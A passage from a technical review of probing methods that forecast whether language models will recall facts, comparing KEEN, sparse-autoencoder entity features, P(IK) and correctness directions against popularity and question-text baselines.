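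For the question-answering task, they trained on 2,223 of the 3,472 PopQA entities, chose settings on another 555, and tested on the remaining 694. The questions cover 42 relation types. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each predictor and the model's accuracy on each entity. Two rows are probes of the same form that read the output of the last attention or feed-forward layer. Another version of KEEN uses the model's output matrix to convert the hidden states into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then keeps the 50 most influential tokens.

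| Predictor | GPT2-XL | Pythia 6B | Pythia 12B | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Attention output | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| KEEN, 50 tokens | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| KEEN, hidden states | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

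These models date from 2019 to 2023, and far stronger ones have replaced them all. The choice of layers mattered little as long as they were not early ones. The last three layers did about as well as the chosen three, and averaging five layers did not improve the results.

On biographies, KEEN's predictions correlated with the share of supported claims at 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. The p-values reported for Vicuna match a test set of only about 40 people, which would give its correlation a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.81. A probe trained only on question-answering accuracy also predicted the factuality of biographies, with a correlation of about 0.6, although the two datasets share almost no entities.

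### Is the comparison with popularity fair?

The table understates how well popularity predicts accuracy, because page views are so skewed that a few very famous entities dominate the Pearson correlation. Accuracy also cannot keep rising in proportion to views, because it stops at 100%. In a footnote, Gottesman and Geva report that they also tried a thresholded logarithm of page views. For Vicuna 13B's biographies, this raised popularity's correlation from 0.37 to 0.65, compared with 0.66 for KEEN. That comparison covers about 40 people, too few for a difference of 0.01 to be meaningful. They report that KEEN did better than log-popularity in every other case, but they don't say by how much.

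The gap is also smaller when measured by squared error. For Vicuna 13B on questions, the squared error was 0.064 for KEEN and 0.086 for page views, which Gottesman and Geva must have rescaled to compare with accuracies. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 25 percentage points for KEEN and 29 for page views. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a model could answer half of all possible questions about an entity, its accuracy on about five random ones would still vary with a standard deviation of about 22 points.

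Page views may also be a poor measure of what a model has read. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often entities occur in Wikidata with how often they occur in Dolma, a public training corpus, and found a correlation of only 0.29 even after taking logarithms. Wikidata counts are not page views, but the result suggests that a popularity score might predict recall poorly even if frequency in the training data predicts it well.

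The larger problem is that KEEN has thousands of weights fitted to the target model's recall labels, while popularity is a single unfitted number. KEEN can therefore learn which kinds of entity get high scores. Scores differ between kinds of entity partly because the dataset has different questions for each, such as a film's genre or country of origin and a person's birthplace or mother.

The vocabulary version of KEEN gives some evidence of this. Tokens such as "Movie", "Players" and "Senator" raise its forecasts, while many of the tokens that lower them are numbers, abbreviations and suffixes. Vicuna 13B's average accuracy was 0.45, but it was 0.63 on questions about *Iron Man 3* and 0.88 on questions about *Friday the 13th Part 2*, both of which score highly for "Movie". Gottesman and Geva interpret such groups as clusters of knowledge. They could also be clusters of easy questions. For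 example, anyone could guess from its title that *Friday the 13th Part 2* is a film.

A fairer baseline would be the same kind of probe, trained on the same entities and labels, but using an embedding of the name from an unrelated text encoder, ideally with log page views added. If KEEN still predicted more accurately, its advantage would be much more likely to come from the target model's own knowledge. Researchers have since trained predictors on the text of whole questions, but apparently nobody has published this test for entity names alone.

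Two of Gottesman and Geva's results partly fill the gap. Probes on the first three layers did worse than KEEN, so the model's later processing makes useful information easier for a probe to read. But the states in those early layers may not yet represent the whole name, which makes them a weaker baseline than a good text encoder. KEEN also succeeded on biographies, where the subjects are all people and a probe that only distinguished films from footballers would fail. KEEN could still rely on a person's apparent profession or nationality.

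KEEN's errors follow a pattern. It forecasts too high for entities that the model knows little about and too low for those it knows well. Gottesman and Geva suggest that a more complex predictor may be necessary, but the pattern alone is weak evidence for that. Minimising squared error pulls uncertain forecasts towards the average. If f is the best possible forecast from the available information, the slope of a line that predicts f from the true accuracy y is

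Var(f) / Var(y) = r²

where r is their correlation. With r = 0.6, the slope is only 0.36, even though no predictor could do better with the same information.

KEEN also scores an entity lower when the model hedges on more of the questions about it, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". This is partly because an answer that only hedges contains no accepted answer and is therefore labeled wrong.

### Features that mark known and unknown entities

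KEEN's weights are spread over thousands of entries. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, instead looked for single features that mark an entity as known or unknown. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Training pushes most of the activations a₁, a₂, a₃, … to zero for any given input. Each direction with its activation is called a feature, and researchers try to interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it is active.

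Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For every feature, they then computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

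To find a general feature, they picked the one whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. A feature that scored 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. They found the unknown-entity feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature. The same happens with the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the invented title "Turquoise Submarine". For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often.

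Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, confirmed the separation on 800 held-out entities. The known-entity feature reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown-entity feature 0.75. These are good scores for single features, but the task leaves out the partly known entities, which are the hardest to classify. Known entities also tend to be popular, so page views would partly separate the two groups too.

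Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the features affect what the model does, by adding a feature's direction d to the hidden state:

h_new = h + αd

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Editing the weights so that the model could not write to this direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Adding the unknown-entity direction also reduced attention from the final position to the entity, especially in the parts of the model that retrieve the entity's attributes. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which upper layers copy the answer from the subject's position. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

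### Does the model rely on these features?

The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, far more than a feature contributes on ordinary text. Che and Li reproduced the effect, raising the share of questions that Gemma 2 2B declined from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-entity feature near the 95th percentile of the values it reaches without intervention. The share changed by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error.

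They also copied feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into one about a known entity reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined to answer. The figure for the known-entity feature was 5%, and neither result was clearly different from zero.

A broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states of known and unknown entities, did better in one model. Copying an unknown entity's value along this direction into a question about a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, but 27% in Gemma 2 2B. When Che and Li made the opposite swap, from a known entity to an unknown one, it removed 7% of the difference in Llama and 61% in Gemma. Llama's refusals therefore respond to the direction but depend little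 on it at that position, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

In another experiment, they asked Gemma 2 2B about the same entity by a common name and by a rare alias, as in "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name, a difference that page views can't predict because they are the same for both names. Copying the entire hidden state at the end of the common name into the question with the alias raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the known-entity feature had no effect. This is good evidence for KEEN's premise that the state at the end of the name holds much of what determines whether recall succeeds.

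*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that clearly separated made-up entities from real ones but made the model less likely to refuse and more likely to fabricate. Such a direction could still be useful for prediction, because a probe only needs information that correlates with failure, even if that information doesn't contribute to the failure.

Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that comes closer to predicting whether a model will answer an individual question correctly. It is active after the question and before the answer, and it separated right from wrong answers by an earlier model, Gemma 2B, with an AUROC of 0.73 once they excluded refusals. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed.

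### Reading training frequency from hidden states

Fact frequency predicts recall well, but computing it requires both the model's training text and the answer. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes training a probe to estimate this frequency from hidden states. Researchers would count how often each fact in the probe's training set occurs in the model's training text, then fit a regression from hidden states to those counts. For a new question, the probe would need only one pass through the model, and a low estimate would trigger a search.

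They propose a second probe for facts with several competing answers. A model may have read very little about who coaches Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, so it should search. It has probably read a lot about Chelsea's coaches, but texts from different years name different people. The second probe would estimate the entropy of these competing answers, and the system would reason for longer before replying when the entropy is high.

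Dey and colleagues have not yet shown that either probe works. Their preliminary experiment used existing uncertainty measures to decide when Llama-2-7b-chat should search. Accuracy on Natural Questions was 2.1 to 3.3 points higher than when the model always searched. This supports selective search but does not test whether counts can be read from activations.

Better evidence comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. For a relation such as which instrument a musician plays, they approximated the model's computation by a linear map from the subject's hidden state s to the state that produces the answer:

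o ≈ Ws + b

They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's state, for example to make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. In OLMo models, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the relation's subjects and answers occur together in the training text, and at 0.66 with subject frequency alone. In OLMo-7B, the maps became reliably good once a relation's subject-answer pairs occurred together about 1,000 times on average. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the threshold was about 4,000.

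Merullo and colleagues then trained a regression to predict the frequency of individual terms from the quality of these maps. The estimates were approximate but much better than those from the model's output probabilities and accuracy. The regression also worked without refitting on a model with different training data. This shows that a model's internals carry information about frequency, but not that a probe can read the count for one fact from one hidden state, because measuring the quality of a map takes many examples and interventions.

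Even a successful count probe might forecast recall worse than a probe trained on recall labels. The LMEnt models failed on some very frequent facts, and a forecast based on frequency would be wrong about all of these even if the frequency estimate were perfect. But counts avoid the grading errors that affect recall labels. A count probe would need the same control as KEEN, since a text encoder might also learn to guess from the wording of a question how often people write about its subject.

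### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated KEEN on a current model. The closest is *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), which tested twelve models from four families, including Gemma-4 and Qwen3. The dataset has 1,200 Polish people and cities, spread evenly from the least to the most viewed on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented names. Brzezinka asked the models who or what each one was and trained a probe on the last prompt token to separate popular entities from invented ones. The probe's token position and training target both differ from KEEN's.

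In the Bielik and PLLuM families, trained on a lot of Polish text, the probe's score rose with page views, with average rank correlations from 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was never above 0.11, and it rose little with model size in Qwen3. Further training on Polish raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. The page views were the same throughout, so the probe must be detecting differences between the models.

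The models also differed in recall. Bielik-11B answered 6% of questions correctly for the least-viewed tenth of entities and 68% for the most-viewed tenth, while Qwen3-14B reached only 16% even for the most-viewed tenth. Brzezinka reports that the probe still helped to predict errors in both models after accounting for log page views and entity type. That would be close to the test KEEN lacks, but Brzezinka calls the question open elsewhere in the same preprint, so the result is provisional.

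Popularity now predicts correctness less consistently across models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 entities into three groups by how many statements Wikidata holds about them, and measured precision, the share of a model's output that was correct. From the least to the most popular group, DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 37% to 48%, while Llama 4 Scout's changed little. GPT-5.4's fell from 69% to 62%, even though it recovered more of the known facts about popular entities. A popularity score would therefore rank GPT-5.4's output in the wrong order of precision, whereas a probe could at least learn the right direction from labels.

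Steering also changes refusals in newer models. Brzezinka added or subtracted one direction in Gemma-4-12B, which raised refusals on well-known entities from 24% to 100% and lowered them on unknown ones from 73% to zero. Kazei increased a single feature in Qwen3-1.7B until the model began a refusal on all 30 questions in a set it had previously answered wrongly. Neither result establishes whether these directions have the same effect at the values they normally take.

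### One score for every question

KEEN's main limit, which Gottesman and Geva acknowledge, is that one score per entity cannot show which fact about it is missing.

Pythia 12B answered eight of the 12 questions about George Washington correctly. KEEN gives all 12 the same score, so its AUROC among them is 0.5, however good the probe is. Predicting a correct answer for all 12 would be right eight times, and no threshold on the score can do better. The known-entity feature has the same problem, but this is not visible in its training labels because they leave out entities on which the model got only one attribute right.

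The short prompt also omits context that a question would supply. The dataset includes entities called "Beck", "Recovery" and "Reds", and "This document describes Beck" doesn't identify which Beck. Other questions, such as how exercise influences mental health, have no suitable entity.

One score can be enough for decisions about a whole entity. For example, a developer could choose subjects for further training using KEEN, which needs one pass through the model per entity. Gottesman and Geva estimate that asking the model the questions instead would take 5 to 27 times as long, not counting the time to grade the answers. Deciding whether to trust the answer to a particular question requires a hidden state that depends on the question as well as the entity.

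## Probing the model's state at the end of the question

The hidden state at the last token of a question can reflect both the entity and what the question asks about it. A probe on that state can predict that the model is likely to recall George Washington's birthplace but unlikely to recall a more obscure fact about him. KEEN would give both facts the same score.

### P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, built an influential early predictor of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. They called its output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They added an extra output, a value head, to language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The head turns the state at the last question token into a probability:

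P(IK) = σ(v · h_θ(x))

Here x is the question, v is the head's weights, and θ is all the weights of the language model. Training adjusted both v and θ, so P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense, which would leave the model fixed. A fully retrained model can also learn anything about question difficulty that a text classifier of the same size could.

The labels came from 30 answers that the model wrote to each TriviaQA question, sampling its tokens at random. If 20 were correct, the training set contained 20 copies of the question marked as known and 10 marked as unknown, so the best possible forecast was 0.67. This scheme counts lucky guesses as knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked integers at random.

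The table shows results for the largest model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. In LAMBADA, the model must supply a missing word in a passage, and GSM8K consists of school math word problems. One version of P(IK) was trained only on TriviaQA, and another was trained on the first four tasks.

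| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well but was not much better than chance on LAMBADA. Its forecasts were low for nearly every LAMBADA passage, so its Brier score there was worse than that of a constant 0.5 forecast. It was mostly underconfident on new tasks. Transfer improved with model size.

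P(IK) also changed with the text in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came first. Adding the article would not change a page-view count, but a text classifier might also learn that a relevant article makes a question easier.

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be learning how hard a question is in general instead of whether it can answer correctly. They tested this only partially, by comparing two models. An AUROC of 0.864 on trivia fits either explanation.

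### A correctness direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues kept the model fixed and scored each question by how far the model's state lies along the line from the average "wrong" state to the average "right" one, measured from the midpoint. Suppose each state had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, −2) for wrong answers and (4, 2) for right ones. The direction w is then (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new question with the state (4, 3) scores (1.5 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 3.3, which is well on the "right" side.

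They computed this direction from TriviaQA questions for six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They tested it on other TriviaQA questions and, without refitting, on five other datasets. Three contain factual questions, each with a fixed wording: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The other two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K.

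The black-box baseline's only input is an embedding of the question from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. It doesn't use page views, counts from training text or the target model's activations, and it is trained on the same TriviaQA labels as the probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted two classifiers to the embeddings, a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. As a separate baseline, they prompted each model to give its confidence, as a percentage, that it could answer the question.

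These are the AUROCs averaged over the six models:

| Predictor | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness direction | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Question embedding, logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Question embedding, XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

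On TriviaQA itself, where the questions were of a familiar kind, the text baseline predicted the target model's recall better than the probe did, without seeing the model's activations. XGBoost beat the probe on all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11, and logistic regression beat it on every model except Llama 3.3 70B. The paper's main table shows only logistic regression, which makes the probe's deficit look smaller than it is.

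The probe did better on the other factual datasets, though much less reliably on Olympic medals. It beat the best baseline by 0.06 to 0.12 on birth years and by 0.07 to 0.22 on cities, depending on the model. (The paper's text gives different ranges, which don't match its table.) On Olympic medals, it lost to the text baseline on Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring 0.586 against 0.622, and was about level with it on Mistral 7B.

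Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifiers rely on accidental patterns in the wording of trivia questions, while the probe detects the model's own competence. That may be right, but the probe also uses a much simpler fitting method, and simple methods often transfer better. XGBoost, the more flexible text classifier, did best on TriviaQA and worse than logistic regression on all three other factual datasets, for every model. The comparison lacks a difference of averages computed from the OpenAI embeddings. If that transferred as well as the probe, the probe's advantage would come from the method, not the activations.

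The comparison also omits popularity. The birth-year questions differ only in the person's name, occupation and country, so success probably depends heavily on how well known the person is. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest probe scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Ranking people by page views would also put both near the top, without any training on trivia questions. The results show that the probe transfers better than a general-purpose text embedding, but not that it outperforms input features chosen for the task.

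### Where the direction fails

On GSM8K, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. These low scores are more likely because the trivia direction doesn't represent this kind of difficulty than because success on a word problem depends on reasoning the model has not yet done at the end of the question. The examples in the prompt gave only final answers, so the models had little encouragement to write out any working. The text classifiers also did poorly.

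Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe this as a split between factual and arithmetic correctness, but the same direction reached 0.78 to 0.86 on plain arithmetic. P(IK) showed the same pattern in 2022: after training on trivia, it scored high on arithmetic and low on GSM8K. Plain arithmetic questions vary obviously in difficulty, from "What is 5 plus 2?" to "What is 531 times 955?", and the models may represent that difficulty much as they represent the obscurity of a fact. A rule that counted digits would probably do well too. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better than the probe on plain arithmetic, scoring 0.91 against 0.84.

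Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, though those for cities and birth years partly agreed. If they all represented the same general sense of knowing the answer, they should point in similar directions. The paper acknowledges that some probably reflect cues specific to their dataset. TriviaQA's direction transferred best, presumably because its questions are so varied that few such cues hold across all of them. The direction from Llama 3.3 70B transferred more consistently than those from the other models.

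### "I don't know" answers

Some of the models occasionally answered "I don't know", although the prompt asked for a specific kind of answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, but found that the questions that produced them had lower probe scores than the questions the model attempted and got wrong. They therefore suggest that the direction could also be interpreted as confidence, with the model declining to answer only when confidence is very low.

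This also makes the AUROC figures harder to interpret, since the probe can raise its score by detecting that the model is about to decline. Detecting wrong answers that the model will state as fact is more useful. The paper doesn't report an AUROC for attempted answers alone, so we can't tell how much the refusals contribute.

The extreme cases suggest that some of these errors are harder to detect with the probe. Among Mistral 7B's wrong answers about birth years, those with high scores were often near misses, such as 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The model probably encodes roughly when Milne lived, and a probe that detects familiarity would give him a high score. One listed error may be in the data, since the table gives 1962 as the correct birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, who died in 1935.

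### Other labels and other baselines

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, report the often-quoted result that a predictor reading the last token of a query can forecast hallucinations with 84.32% accuracy, averaged over 15 types of task. The target model was Llama2-7B. The predictor is a small neural network with a gate:

H = down(up(x) × SiLU(gate(x)))

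where x is the hidden state, "up", "gate" and "down" are matrices, and SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. The hidden state has 4,096 entries and the network's middle layer has 11,008, so "up" and "gate" alone contain about 90 million weights. A linear probe on the same state has about 4,000.

Only some of the 15 tasks test recall. The others include translation, summarization, correcting grammar and converting numbers, where the prompt supplies most of what the model needs. Prediction accuracy was 82.55% on question answering, but even this category includes reading comprehension and arithmetic. It was 74.22% on dialogue and 96.00% on number conversion. Number conversion also had the fewest hallucinations, so always predicting a good answer might have been nearly as accurate on that task.

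The labels make the task easier as well. Ji and colleagues scored every response with three automatic measures: word overlap with the reference, whether the response follows logically from the reference or context, and a score based on generated questions. They labeled a response good or bad only when all three agreed. This avoids some grading errors but leaves out the ambiguous cases, which are probably the hardest to predict.

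None of the three baselines was a classifier trained on the text of the query. Two used the model's answer to a direct question about whether it could answer accurately, which was almost always yes. The third used the query's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its wording is, with the threshold that worked best on the training data. Perplexity reached only 50.36% on translation but 92.08% on turning data into text. If one number about the query can do that well, a good text classifier could rival the probe on some of these tasks.

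Ji and colleagues also trained their network to distinguish BBC headlines from 2020, which Llama2-7B had probably seen in training, from 2024 headlines, published after its release. The network was about 80% accurate. They matched the two sets for length and overall meaning, which removes some obvious cues, but a reader who follows the news could still date many headlines from the people and events they mention. This accuracy, too, needs to be compared with that of a text classifier.

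Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, came closer to testing recall of individual facts. Their questions cover football players, films, cities and songs, with four relations for each kind of entity. Gemma 2 2B recalled some facts but not others for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities. A predictor that gives each entity a single score has to be wrong about at least one fact for each of these 1,865.

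Their labels, however, depend on how highly the model ranks the correct answer's tokens, not on what it would reply. A fact counts as known if more of these tokens are among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse is true. This method avoids grading errors from string matching, but a fact could count as known even if the model ranks the right answer 400th and replies with something else. The labels may also partly reflect how common the answer's tokens are, since a common token tends to rank higher than a rare one in any context.

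A linear probe at the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.90 on both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. On the older Pythia models, it reached 0.84 to 0.86 for those with at least 1.4 billion parameters, but only 0.55 for the one with 70 million. For some models, the probe's accuracy was only slightly above the baseline. On Pythia 1.4B, it was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the baseline. The gap was much larger on Gemma 2 2B, where the probe was right 82.0% of the time and the baseline 50.9%.

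Tamoyan and colleagues call this a random baseline. The baseline shows that the probe found some signal, but it can't separate the model's knowledge from the difficulty of the question. They noticed that the phrasing of some question templates created spurious correlations and switched to a template without them. That removes one kind of shortcut, but the entity and the relation are still visible in the text.

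Even crude input features can beat chance. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests. A probe at the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone reached 0.657. The task was coding rather than recall, but a probe's score on factual questions also needs to be compared with what the text alone can predict.

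### Position, layer, form and training data

In a chat model, the prompt usually continues for a few tokens after the question to mark the start of the reply. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a separate linear probe for each layer at each of these token positions. It selects the best probe on validation questions and evaluates it once on the test set, so that choosing among many probes doesn't inflate the result.

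The information at the last token comes partly from earlier tokens. Ji and colleagues measured how much each word of a query influenced the probe's prediction, and found that parts of unfamiliar names and other key terms mattered most. For example, "amniotes" had a large effect in a question about when early amniotes split into two groups. This suggests that a probe at the end of the question still depends a lot on how familiar the entity is to the model.

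The best layer varies between studies. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the model. The best layer for TriviaQA was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 18 of 36 in Ministral 8B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Tamoyan and colleagues also report a peak in the intermediate layers, while Ji and colleagues got their best results from the deepest layers. Ji and colleagues used a more flexible network and a wider range of tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

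A layer that works well for one dataset may be a poor choice for another. In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 gave an AUROC of 0.835 on plain arithmetic, whereas layer 32 gave 0.979. On GSM8K, moving from layer 76 to layer 32 raised the AUROC from 0.499, which is chance, to 0.625. The higher scores are slightly inflated if the layer was selected on the same questions used for scoring, but the gain of 0.14 on arithmetic is large. The trivia direction therefore did poorly on GSM8K partly because of the layer at which it was measured.

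More complex probes bring modest gains. When Ji and colleagues replaced their gated network with an ordinary one, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on question answering and by 3.1 on dialogue. Neither network is linear, so this comparison doesn't show how well a linear probe would do. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose to test only a linear probe, and note that a more flexible classifier might predict better. This matters for the TriviaQA result, which compares their simplest possible probe with up to 150 decision trees.

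The probe needs little data. With 160 labeled trivia questions it performed reasonably well, and with 2,560 it matched the result from the full 48,540. Probes on larger models needed fewer examples. Part of the reason so little data is enough is that the method relies on averages, which stabilize quickly as the sample grows.

### How probes break on new questions

When a probe fails on a new dataset, many things have usually changed at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated three of these changes in medical question answering. The model receives a question with a proposed answer and has to say whether the answer is medically correct. A probe at the end of this prompt predicts whether the answer is correct. The study therefore tests whether a linear direction still predicts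 correctness when the questions change, but not whether it predicts what the model will recall.

The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a question set based on American medical licensing exams, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, abbreviated clinical notes, and casual internet writing. They trained the probes on the textbook versions. On new questions in the textbook style, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.775 across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

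| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Corpus: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Corpus: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes reached AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA barely changed the score (0.559 against 0.561), so the format apparently wasn't the cause. Mishra and colleagues conclude, by elimination, that the cause is how the exam's writers construct the questions, most plausibly the wrong answers. A recall probe doesn't evaluate a proposed answer, so it wouldn't fail for exactly this reason. But it could still learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong in one dataset, and that pattern might not hold in another.

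The difference between style and corpus is less certain than it looks in the table. For each style, Mishra and colleagues reported the result from the layer that did best on the test questions, but for the new corpora they kept the layer chosen on MedQA. With other ways of choosing the layer, the average loss from a change of style was between 0.08 and 0.16. The top of that range is larger than the loss on MMLU but smaller than the loss on MedMCQA.

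Training the probe on all four styles instead of only textbook prose raised its score by 0.06 on the other three styles and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. A small neural network scored only 0.04 higher than the linear probe. The difference-of-averages method lost less than logistic regression when the style changed (0.075, against 0.095) and did better on clinical notes, the hardest style. This supports the suspicion that some of the out-of-distribution advantage in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results comes from their simple method.

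Ji and colleagues found similar limits across tasks. Their predictor trained on question answering was right 73% of the time on question-answering datasets it had not seen and 65% of the time on translation. A predictor trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A broader comparison, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), found that probes for the uncertainty of generated answers do well on data like their training data but largely fail on other data, where almost none beat a baseline that needs no training and uses only the model's output probabilities. That baseline is not available before the model answers, but the result suggests that a probe which works on one dataset may not have found a general signal of correctness.

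A probe can also rank new questions well but need a different cut-off for them. On Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked city questions with an AUROC of 0.84. With a cut-off chosen on trivia, however, its forecasts were right only 50% of the time, compared with 77% when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted both the direction and the cut-off on city questions. In the medical study, the best cut-off for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

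The probe's probabilities are also unreliable. Mishra and colleagues found an average gap of 0.34 between its forecasts and the actual share of correct answers. Rescaling the scores using a small set of labeled questions reduced the gap to 0.135, still well above the 0.05 that researchers usually consider acceptable. A system that searches whenever the forecast falls below a fixed value would therefore need labeled examples of the questions it will receive, even if the probe's ranking transfers perfectly to them.

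## How much of a probe's score comes from the question text

A probe can score well just by recognising which kinds of question a model usually gets wrong. To find out how much of the score depends on hidden states, researchers train a second predictor on the same questions and recall labels but give it only the question text. Such a predictor can outscore the probe, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifiers did on TriviaQA. How much of the score researchers attribute to the hidden states depends on how good the text predictor is and how they compare the two scores.

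### Building a predictor from text

The simplest text predictor gives each word a weight. Kazei uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), in which a word counts for more if the question repeats it and if few other questions contain it. A common form is

weight(t, q) = (1 + ln count(t, q)) × ln(N / n(t))

where count(t, q) is how often term t occurs in question q, N is the number of training questions, and n(t) is the number that contain t. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 questions contain "who" and five contain "laureate". In a question that uses each word once, "who" gets a weight of ln 2.5, about 0.9, and "laureate" gets ln 200, about 5.3. Kazei also counts pairs of neighbouring words, and drops any term that occurs in only one question or in more than 95% of them.

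Each question is now a long list of weights, nearly all of them zero. A logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, learns a coefficient for each term. If the target model fails most training questions that contain the word "laureate", that word gets a negative coefficient and lowers the predicted chance of recall for new questions that contain it. A name that appears in no training question has no coefficient, so this predictor learns about topics and templates but almost nothing about new entities.

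Another of Kazei's predictors uses only eight numbers: the question's length in characters and in words, its counts of capitalised words, digits and commas, whether it mentions a year, which year, and whether it ends with a question mark.

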